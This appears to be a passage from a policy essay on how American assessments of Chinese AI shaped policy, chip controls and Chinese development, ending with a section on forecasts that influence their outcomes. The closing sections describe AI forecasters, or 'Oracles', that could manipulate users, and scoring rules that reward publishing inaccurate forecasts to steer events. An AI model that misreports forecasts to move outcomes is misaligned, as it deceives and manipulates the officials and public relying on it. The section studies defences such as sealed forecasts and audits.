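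Two senior House Republicans also urged Trump to support cheap American models, warning of China's growing dominance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Their focus on cheap models suggests they were responding to Chinese companies' low prices and free models, not just to a general fear of China.

Both sides of the debate over regulation could also use the same figure. Those who wanted less regulation argued that a shrinking lead left no time for it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) cites the fall in the performance gap from nine percent to two in thirteen months as a reason to keep regulating. He argues that a lead that disappears within months isn't worth giving up safety rules for. Trump insisted in September 2026 that the United States was ahead and would stay ahead, but he was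 no keener on regulation than those who feared losing the lead.

### Money that would have come anyway

Most American spending on AI has an obvious cause other than China, which is that companies have expected to make a great deal of money from AI since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In testimony to the House China committee, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, cited a forecast that big technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026. That is about 360 times the Pentagon's AI request for 2024. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI is more than seven times that request.

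CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes the American boom to an expectation that AI will soon make the economy much more productive. Fear of China may have made investment easier by helping companies get permits, power and favorable rules. But counting the whole $650 billion as a response to assessments of China would greatly overestimate k.

Competition with China has been a more useful argument for companies seeking to avoid regulation. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, a press photographer captured his notes, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. According to AI Now, an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper in 2021 warning that new competition laws would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials then made the same case in a letter,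 and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations that big technology companies funded or supported.

The argument that regulation would help China has had mixed success. Biden rejected it in July 2021 when he ordered tougher competition policy, saying that the answer to foreign monopolies was not to tolerate domestic ones. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main objection was that it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses. In May 2025 the House voted to ban state AI regulation for ten years, and supporters said the country would lose to China without the ban. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

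The argument also assumes that China doesn't regulate AI. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) point out that the Communist Party has regulated it seriously since 2021, starting with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and that Chinese companies have kept competing. They don't think regulation helped China catch up, only that a country can regulate AI and still compete.

Other people have used the same warning to sell products. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Robert Kahn had made a similar five-to-one claim about Japan in 1982. Wang's company, Scale, had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive said that either America or its adversaries would "own AI", won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

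Companies can also profit from reassuring assessments of Chinese AI. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and earns more when it can sell chips to China. Critics of the race story have financial ties too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The same funder supported CSET and RAND, two of the institutions that Transformer credits with shaping Biden's policy. As with the competing estimates of Soviet missiles, these interests don't establish who is right.

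### What race framing does to public opinion

If describing AI development as a race made voters want more military spending or less regulation, politicians would have a reason to describe it that way whatever their view of China. The experiments so far don't show much effect.

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Some first read a randomly chosen news article. One article quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. A third carried the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for all humanity.

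According to GovAI, the article about staying ahead had little effect on support for either military investment or cooperation. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. Many people supported both policies, and answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05).

The experiment probably understates the effect of race framing. Everyone in it, including people who read no article, first learned that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. It therefore compared stronger and weaker exposure to the race story, with no unexposed group. Many Americans also already thought well of Chinese AI. In the same survey, 52 percent rated China's AI research above average or best in the world, against 46 percent for American research.

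People seem to react more to a definite claim about a rival's weapons. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI weapons, and 53 percent did if another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). That 14-point rise is the best evidence that an assessment could change public support for military spending. But respondents only had to suppose that the rival's programme existed, while a published estimate would first have to persuade them that it did.

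Race arguments have done less to reduce support for regulation. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. An earlier poll by the company found majorities for keeping the American lead and for slowing China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar preference for regulation in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, whose members include actors and musicians who fear AI will take their work. None of these polls presented the China argument to only some voters, chosen at random, so they show that regulation is popular despite the argument but not how much the argument reduces support for it.

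In RAND's 2025 survey of 2,000 people, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least six out of ten. People who knew more about AI cared more about leading, but they were no more worried about China leading. RAND concluded that this worry came from people's general views of China. If so, a new assessment of Chinese models would change few voters' minds. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats considered it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

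Voters may matter less here than the professionals who read and write assessments. *Under Pressure*, a draft paper by Cerny and Truex (2024), draws on more than 50 interviews and a survey of nearly 500 Americans who work on foreign policy and national security. Opinions on China varied more than critics had feared, but many participants complained of "hawkflation", a tendency for views to sound tougher than they are, and about a quarter reported professional pressure. An analyst who privately expects slow Chinese progress may therefore publish something more alarming, much as Cold War estimators leaned towards the worst case.

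Competitive pressure can also affect the people building AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants play a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. It attributes the unsafe choices partly to fear of falling behind and to what the opponent did, as well as to the players' taste for risk. A game with small stakes is only weak evidence of how real developers behave, but if they respond the same way, an estimate that shows a rival catching up could make them less careful even if no law or budget changes.

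### Whether the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, called the race story "the most dangerous fiction" in a 2025 paper. He and his colleagues object to a strong version of it, in which both governments are racing to build AGI because the first to succeed will permanently dominate the other. They say Beijing is not in that race, because it treats AI mainly as a way to improve the economy. If so, American insistence on a race could persuade China to start one, and it makes cooperation on safety harder. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, a Chinese participant said the Action Plan's opening line had weakened people in China arguing for safety rules.

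In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that a leader could at some stage make its advantage permanent. Rendall and colleagues also take that danger seriously. Like him, they judge that China does not yet appear "bent on racing to superintelligence", and they want the United States to avoid provoking it.

The writer Dan Wang doubts that a lead in AI would be decisive. He argues that Chinese companies are close enough behind to follow soon after an American lab succeeded, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes his view and adds that coming first mattered during the Second World War but less clearly in the Cold War. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts objects to the race story on different grounds, arguing that going fast may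 be a bad choice even for a country that cares only about itself.

Defenders of the warnings reply that China did what the warnings said it would, and that the policies they led to have slowed it down. Chinese companies now build models that rival the best American ones, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued that China could surpass democracies economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In a debate at Johns Hopkins University, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund and the former congressman Will Hurd defended chip controls. Gorman quoted DeepSeek's chief executive complaining that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money (IT Brief).

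China's progress cannot settle the argument, because each side can explain it. Suppose an observer in 2026 finds Chinese models six months behind American ones. If the warnings had no influence on China, it would be six months behind without them, and the forecasters were right. If American alarm and controls spurred Beijing to spend more, China might otherwise be a year behind, and the forecasters helped make their forecasts come true. If the controls worked, China might otherwise have caught up, and the forecasters were too cautious.

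The two sides also use China's progress to answer different questions. Critics of the race story mostly dispute what the Chinese government is trying to do. A good model from a private Chinese company is weak evidence about that, since DeepSeek would want to build one even if the government had no interest in AGI.

The NSCAI's warning that China could take the lead if trends did not change is especially hard to test, because the United States then changed its policy. Like Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning about Japan, it is consistent with China overtaking the United States or not doing so. Testing it would require evidence of when Chinese officials and companies decided to spend more, and whether they gave American documents or controls as the reason.

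## How China responded to American assessments and controls

Chinese government files on AI are closed, so outsiders cannot read Beijing's reasons for spending more. But Beijing publishes its plans, Chinese specialists discuss American AI in open journals, and economists can track Chinese companies through customs and patent records.

### Where the 2017 plan came from

The State Council finished its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the planners call AI "a new focus of international competition" and write that the major developed countries are trying to seize the initiative. They admit that China lacks high-end chips, core algorithms and original results in basic theory. They wanted China to keep pace with the world's best by 2020 and to become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030.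 Their 2030 target for the core industry was more than 1 trillion yuan, nearly seven times the 2020 target.

Two events in 2016 may have prompted the plan. In March, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In October, the White House published two reports on AI, including the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). In *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Allen and Kania (2017) compared the American and Chinese documents, which both called for more long-term research funding, cooperation between companies and government, training for specialists and work on AI's risks. The similarities extended to policy details, and Allen and Kania thought a reader could easily suppose that the Chinese drafters had consulted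 the American reports.

The plan's drafters had probably read the reports. But its research funding and training don't show that the reports alarmed them, since almost any government would include both in an AI plan.

The plan also has a Chinese source, which matches its list of research subjects more closely. The computer scientist Pan Yunhe led a project called "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China" and played a central part in drafting the plan, according to an author biography on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) lists five subjects: big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media intelligence, combinations of human and machine intelligence, and autonomous systems. All five appear together in the plan's targets for 2020.

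Officials had domestic motives too. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers called the plan "not a moonshot" and compared it to a list for Santa Claus, full of goals such as cheaper healthcare for an ageing population. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought that the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, was using AI to stay relevant. Elsa Kania, in the same analysis, put more weight on international competition. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* describes Chinese technology companies investing heavily in AI well before the government set targets.

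American progress may well have made the plan more prominent and urgent, but much of its content came from work already under way in China. AlphaGo and the White House reports were also not assessments of China. If they influenced Beijing, then China was the home country in this case, studying a rival's strength and acting on what it learned.

### What Chinese strategists wrote about America

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, mostly by military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. The 1988 article describes American software for military decisions and says China should "have some sense of urgency". Chinese writers then largely ignored the subject until 2015.

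Their interest grew after the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy in late 2014, a plan to preserve American military superiority through new technology. Many Chinese strategists took it as an attempt to stay ahead of China and Russia. AlphaGo was a further shock. The most cited of the 140 articles explains how the program worked and what similar methods could do for military command. Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese military's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, wrote elsewhere that China could catch up gradually in older military technology, but warned that with AI, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up".

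These articles are good evidence of anxiety, but they don't show that it changed budgets. The sample contains only articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, so it over-represents enthusiasts. Some of the authors also stood to gain from higher spending. Wang Li, who wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up", worked for China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that makes military electronics. His argument for the Chinese defence industry was much like the one Robert Kahn had made for American computer science when he cited Japan. A few authors disagreed, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that reforms built on a vague idea of AI's prospects could damage the armed forces.

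Chinese and American specialists each stressed the other country's strength. American policymakers heard that China was winning, while Chinese specialists wrote about catching up. Some thought China trailed even Israel and Russia in using military AI. New America called the 2017 reports of a Chinese lead unfounded. A briefing for senior Chinese officials, translated in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, lists the United States first among the countries with national AI strategies.

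Each country's AI plans worried specialists in the other. Chinese strategists read the White House reports of 2016 as a sign that Washington was making AI a national strategy, and Americans soon read the Chinese plan as the start of a new space race. *The US Factor* ends by warning that these anxieties could turn an AI conflict into a "self-fulfilling prophecy". The fear is reasonable, but the 140 articles are evidence only of what Chinese specialists thought.

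### Chips

The best-documented way that assessments of Chinese AI may have influenced Beijing is through the chip controls that American officials adopted in October 2022, partly because of those assessments, and tightened in 2023 and 2024. Beijing wanted its own chips long before the controls. The 2017 plan lists chips among China's weaknesses, and the first national chip fund dates from 2014. The third fund, which the government registered in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), according to a Reuters figure on the website *Intelligence Portal (2026)*. The controls may have made the third fund larger, but the first two funds suggest that China would have created it anyway.

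Nvidia has lost much of the Chinese market to domestic chipmakers. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 percent of that market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). By the time Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 there, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead. The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 34 percent and Huawei's at 28 percent in the first half of 2026 (*Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, TechNode, 2026). *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) puts the combined share of Chinese makers at more than half.

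Market share doesn't measure how many chips China has. If Washington blocks Nvidia's deliveries, Huawei's share rises even if Huawei sells no more than before. But Huawei is selling more, and expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Chips are cut from silicon discs called wafers, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

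Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei relies partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, its output might stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, uses such comparisons to argue for keeping the controls. The council's *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate. If Huawei's output were 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, a hundredfold rise would bring it to four times Nvidia's 2026 output, and Nvidia would need to grow more than eightfold in a year for the claim to hold.

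CFR's more useful estimate is that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If so, a strict ban withholds the equivalent of years of domestic production. The controls also raise the cost of making chips in China, because they cover chipmaking machines. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented, so developers will probably keep training models on Western chips whenever they can get them.

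### What happened to the companies

Economists have studied earlier and broader American restrictions, and their results appear to conflict. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, examined a 2007 rule on goods with military uses. The American government first proposed restricting 77 categories of goods and then dropped 18, so the economists could compare Chinese companies that had imported restricted goods with similar companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

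The controls succeeded in cutting imports. Relative to the comparison group, affected companies' imports of the restricted goods fell by 89.5 percent from the United States and by 55.4 percent from the whole world, so they did not simply buy elsewhere. But their research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before, though probably from a very low base, since they were only 4.4 percentage points more likely to file any at all.

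Since 2013, the United States has added more than 1,300 Chinese firms to the Entity List, a register of organisations to which American companies generally cannot export without a licence. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58 percent, its workforce by 33 percent and its assets by 36 percent, but did not make it noticeably more likely to go bankrupt. The data can't show whether listed firms moved business into new companies. If they did, the actual losses were smaller.

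Albertson and colleagues cite four studies in which listed firms did more research or filed more patents. But *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that American sanctions reduced the number and quality of patents, mainly because the targeted firms worked less with American inventors. The effect was smaller for firms that already had many patents and for those in fields where China was close to the American level.

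Some of these findings are compatible, since a listed company can shrink while its Chinese suppliers gain customers and do more research, and strong companies can adapt where weak ones can't. The findings on listed firms' own patents still conflict. None of the studies measures AI progress. They also all compare affected firms with others, so if affected firms hired engineers away from the rest, they would file more patents without any increase in China's total.

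### Smaller budgets, open models

Chinese developers also changed how they build models. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American rules. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers turned relatively more towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models or adapting them by retraining only a small part.

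They also counted "forks" on GitHub, the main website for sharing software. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes to work on it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, and by 0.012 among American developers, or about one every year and a half. The gap was widest around restrictions on computing power.

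Jin and colleagues present this as an association. Chinese developers may have copied more projects partly because Chinese companies were releasing better models in those years. Support for openness also predates the controls, since the 2017 plan already listed "open-source and open" among its basic principles. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) suggests that scarce chips encouraged many of the Chinese innovations, and that American controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it has some interest in presenting them as successful.

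A training method that needs less compute is useful whether or not a company is short of chips. If Chinese developers get more Nvidia chips, they can apply what they learned when chips were scarce to much larger models. This is one way controls could slow China at first and help it later.

### Fewer announcements

American reactions have also made Chinese progress harder to see. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)*, a study that tries to count the world's largest AI machines, announcements of new Chinese supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to American sanctions. The study judges that China probably published less as a result, and that owners who had installed smuggled chips had even more reason to keep quiet. Its database covers only 10 to 20 percent of Chinese computing power, but that share has stayed roughly constant, so the new secrecy did little further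 harm to its count.

In this case an assessment influenced the evidence for the next one. Estimators who can't tell how large Chinese computing clusters are may assume the worst case, as their predecessors did with Soviet missiles.

### Adoption and the question of AGI

China's current AI policy centres on the AI+ Initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy. Zhang and Huo (2025) described its principles in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, quoting Xi Jinping's call for self-reliance and a focus on applications. Huo directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body. Beijing adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026 and published draft export controls on Chinese AI technologies in October. The draft controls suggest that Chinese officials now believe they have a lead worth protecting in some areas.

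Several Western specialists conclude that Beijing isn't trying to build AGI first. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI for other ends. In *China is running multiple AI races*, he describes Chinese companies competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of limits on the industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke report in The Wire China that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubt AGI is close, and that the leadership has not made it a national target. When Zhipu and DeepSeek produced models close to the Western frontier in 2024, the government responded by pushing adoption harder.

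The investment figures are consistent with this. Private investors put $258.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford HAI figures reported by Futurism. But these figures leave out state money, and a country that wanted to race but couldn't raise the funds or buy the chips would have similar figures.

However, the heads of Chinese companies do name AGI as their goal, and official silence is weak evidence about secret intentions. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could provoke a real one, which would be the clearest case of an assessment driving the progress it describes, but so far this is a prediction. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is odd for a government convinced that it is in a race for superintelligence.

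### The safety debate in China

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the language of a race is already doing harm. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that it makes speed the priority in both countries, discourages companies and officials from sharing information, and leads each government to see the other's precautions as hostile. Officials who propose cooperation risk appearing to concede an advantage. Xiao particularly worries that one side will mistake the other's AI failure for an attack, when low trust and fast systems leave little time to check. Xiao proposes modest remedies, such as exchanges on safety testing and a channel for reporting incidents.

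Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke give more specific examples of lost cooperation. The international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List. China still set up its own counterpart to the safety institutes in February 2025, so talk of a race has not stopped Chinese work on safety. Xiao's claim is harder to test because it names no Chinese safety measure that officials dropped for fear of falling behind. The closest thing to a direct report is the Shanghai participant's complaint about the American Action Plan, which is one person's impression.

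### Faster, slower or in another direction

Almost all this evidence concerns Chinese reactions to what Americans built, planned or banned, and hardly any of it shows a Chinese official reacting to an American estimate of Chinese AI. The direct response d in the two-country model therefore remains a guess. The response to American action, m, is much better documented, but its sign differs between parts of the industry.

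For computing power, m has been negative. Chinese developers have had fewer and worse chips than they wanted, and Epoch AI's forecasts imply that this will continue for at least two more years. For domestic chipmaking, m is probably positive, because the controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Beijing's pressure on buyers also contributed, and would probably have existed in some form without the controls.

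Nobody has managed to separate how much American controls slowed the progress of Chinese models from how much they spurred it. Chinese developers stayed within months of the American frontier while short of chips, so the shortage did not cripple them, but with more computing power they might have caught up. The claim that the controls changed the direction of Chinese development is easier to defend. Scarcity made efficient training more valuable, and uncertain access to American technology gave companies another reason to use and release open models.

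The balance may also shift over time. Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease as production grows towards 2030, leaving the weaker performance of Huawei's chips as the main constraint. If Chinese engineers overcome that too, China will have a chip industry that American controls helped to create and can no longer hold back. By 2035, the controls could then appear to have sped China up, although there is good reason to say that they had slowed it down as of 2026.

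## How to make and score a forecast that influences its outcome

An analyst who accepts that a forecast of Chinese AI progress may change that progress still has to give a number. The analyst can use it to predict what will happen after readers react, what will happen under a particular policy, or what would have happened if nobody had read the forecast.

### Allowing for the readers

To make a self-consistent forecast, an analyst needs to estimate what the rival would do if nobody published anything and how much each rise in the published figure would change that.

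Suppose a rival government has a 30 percent chance of starting a state programme to build AGI within three years if nobody publishes a forecast, and readers currently believe the chance is 10 percent. Each point above 10 in a published forecast adds half a point to the true chance, because the home country responds in ways that alarm the rival. Publishing 30 percent would raise the true chance to 40 percent. The analyst publishes 50 percent, because the true chance then rises to 50 percent as well.

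If the analyst did this for many rivals, about half would start programmes, as forecast, even though each forecast would have made a programme 20 percentage points more likely.

A small error in the estimated reaction also changes the forecast. If each point in the forecast adds 0.6 points to the outcome instead of 0.5, the self-consistent forecast is 60 percent. For Chinese AI as a whole, it's unclear from the evidence whether the reaction is positive or negative, so its size can't be estimated that precisely.

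Institutions can at least keep records that would let someone later estimate how much a forecast influenced its outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that a model fitted only to circumstances and results becomes inaccurate when the published predictions change, and that its error grows with the strength of the reaction to them. The records therefore have to include each forecast, the evidence behind it and what happened next.

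Repeated revision can also lead a forecaster to a self-consistent figure without any estimate of how readers will react. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that a prediction market also ends up close to a self-consistent figure if each trader is small. But there may be several such figures. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate once published. A forecaster who starts at 55 percent and keeps revising drifts down to 10, while one who starts at 65 climbs to 90. If the event were a rival's crash programme, an analyst's first guess could determine whether it became likely or unlikely.

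### One forecast for each policy

Sometimes no single forecast can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified epidemic as an example. The government orders social distancing if the published chance of a large outbreak is above 50 percent. Distancing always prevents a large outbreak, and without it one is certain. Any forecast above 50 percent therefore makes the true chance zero, and any other forecast makes it 100 percent, so every possible forecast is wrong. Perdomo's random switching between two forecasts would be well calibrated here but useless to the government.

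A forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing a conditional forecast, which gives a separate figure for each policy. In the epidemic example, the forecaster says a large outbreak is certain without distancing and will not happen with it. The government chooses distancing, no large outbreak follows, and both statements were true.

An AI forecaster might say that China has a 30 percent chance of matching the best American model by 2028 if Washington tightens its chip controls, and a 60 percent chance otherwise. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend forecasts of this kind in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review. They point out that officials who are told only that an event has a 20 percent chance learn little about whether a particular action would change it.

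A conditional forecast works only if it affects the outcome solely through the stated policy and no hidden factor influences both the policy and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if forecasters know only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when these requirements hold.

A published forecast of China's AI progress that is conditional on American policy can easily change the outcome even if that policy stays the same. Chinese officials may read that China has a 60 percent chance of catching up without new controls, and spend more to make sure it does. The forecaster can account for this by adding Beijing's spending to the conditions, but each added condition multiplies the number of forecasts. Three levels of control and three of Chinese spending already require nine forecasts.

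Secret intelligence is a likely hidden factor. If Washington tightens controls whenever its spies report a Chinese breakthrough, tight controls will tend to come just before rapid Chinese progress, and a forecaster who relied on past records would conclude that controls speed up that progress.

The conditions also have to be specific. "Tighter controls" could mean a ban on one chip or on every chipmaking machine, and a forecast could still influence which of these the government chooses. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates the same problem with a lunch example in which a professor lists the nearby restaurants but not the dishes. Hudson proposes splitting the full list of options in half, asking for a forecast for each half, keeping the better half and repeating. Ten rounds are enough for about a thousand options.

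### Sealed forecasts

Forecasters can also try to predict what would happen without publication, but nobody can score such a forecast once people have read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, solve this by hiding some forecasts at random, so that those can be scored. They were writing about Oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, and feared that a clever one would choose answers that manipulated its users.

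In one design for an AI forecaster, called an Oracle, an automatic system randomly hides a small share of the answers. No person ever sees these. The system stores them and scores them after the event. People read all the other answers, but the Oracle is rewarded only for the hidden ones, so it does best by always predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke used a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody read the forecast, a company earned a fixed amount. When investors read it, the company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 if nobody read its forecast earned 7.8 after investors read a forecast of 6. Publishing a forecast of 10.5 would have produced no error,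 because the company would then have earned 10.5, but it would have inflated the company's profit by 75 percent.

A forecasting office could copy the design by choosing at random which forecasts to keep secret. If it wrote 100 forecasts a year about a rival's AI, it could draw ten by lottery, withhold them, and score only those. It could also begin to estimate the reaction to publication by comparing outcomes for the secret and published forecasts, because the lottery supplies the randomness that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues look for.

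The lottery has serious practical problems. It might lock away a warning that the government badly needed, and analysts who know what is in a sealed forecast may repeat it in a briefing. Other institutions will also publish their own estimates. Armstrong and O'Rorke describe a version of this problem when they warn users not to ask a second Oracle the same question if the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Similarly, if one think tank seals its estimate while five others publish theirs, the sealed estimate describes a world in which people have read the other five.

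*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes hiding answers only inside the system's model of the world, so that users always receive the real ones. The forecast then depends on how well that model represents a world in which the answer is hidden. The paper also notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. A baseline forecast suits this purpose because it describes what would happen if readers ignored it.

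Some questions need none of these precautions. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking about things that don't depend on whether the answer becomes known. For example, publishing an estimate of how many data centres China has already built can't change that number, but publishing a forecast for 2030 could change how many it builds.

### Why accuracy scores reward steering

The usual test of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Statisticians call the score "proper" because forecasters who can't influence the event get the best average by reporting the true chance.

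With influence, that is no longer so. The computer scientist Alan Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a case in which the true chance moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose the event is that a rival deploys a dangerous AI system, and its chance is 60 percent if the forecast has no effect. Call the published forecast q and the resulting chance r. If r moves four tenths of the way towards q, then

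r = 0.4q + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4q + 0.36

The event happens with chance r and costs the forecaster (1 − q)². Otherwise the cost is q². The expected score is

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = r − 2rq + q²

Substituting for r gives

0.2q² − 0.32q + 0.36

This is lowest when 0.4q = 0.32, or q = 0.8. The forecaster therefore publishes 80 percent, which raises the true chance from 60 to 68 percent.

An honest forecast of 60 percent would have been exactly right, but the forecaster gets a better score from an inaccurate forecast because it moves the true chance further from 50 percent. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of two terms. The first is (q − r)², the squared gap between the forecast q and the true chance r. The second is r(1 − r), which measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when r is 50 percent.

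| Published forecast | Resulting chance | Error | Unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.058 | 0.182 | 0.240 |

A forecast of 80 percent adds an error of 0.014 but makes the event 0.022 easier to predict, for a net gain of only 0.008. More influence makes the temptation to misreport much stronger. If the chance moves halfway towards the forecast, the report that scores best is 100 percent, which raises the true chance to 80 percent.

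Forecasters have the opposite incentive when an event is less likely than not. If the rival's chance of deploying the system were 40 percent, a report of 20 percent would have the best expected Brier score, and publishing it would lower the true chance to 32 percent. Brier scoring therefore encourages forecasters to exaggerate likely threats and play down unlikely ones.

In the bank-run example, a forecaster who publishes 10 or 90 percent is exactly right and can expect a Brier score of 0.09. On the same curve, announcing that a run is certain makes its chance 94.6 percent and brings a better expected score of 0.054. The Brier score therefore rewards announcing a panic more than either accurate forecast, including the 10 percent forecast that would have kept the bank fairly safe.

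### Repairing the score

Chan proposes fining forecasters who misreport. Suppose an auditor catches some of them, and the expected fine equals the squared gap between the published figure and the honest one. In the 60 percent example, the report that pays the forecaster most then falls from 80 percent to about 63. No fine, however large, makes the honest report exactly optimal while the forecaster also earns a proper accuracy score. Chan therefore suggests paying forecasters a flat fee and auditing them, so they gain nothing by steering the outcome.

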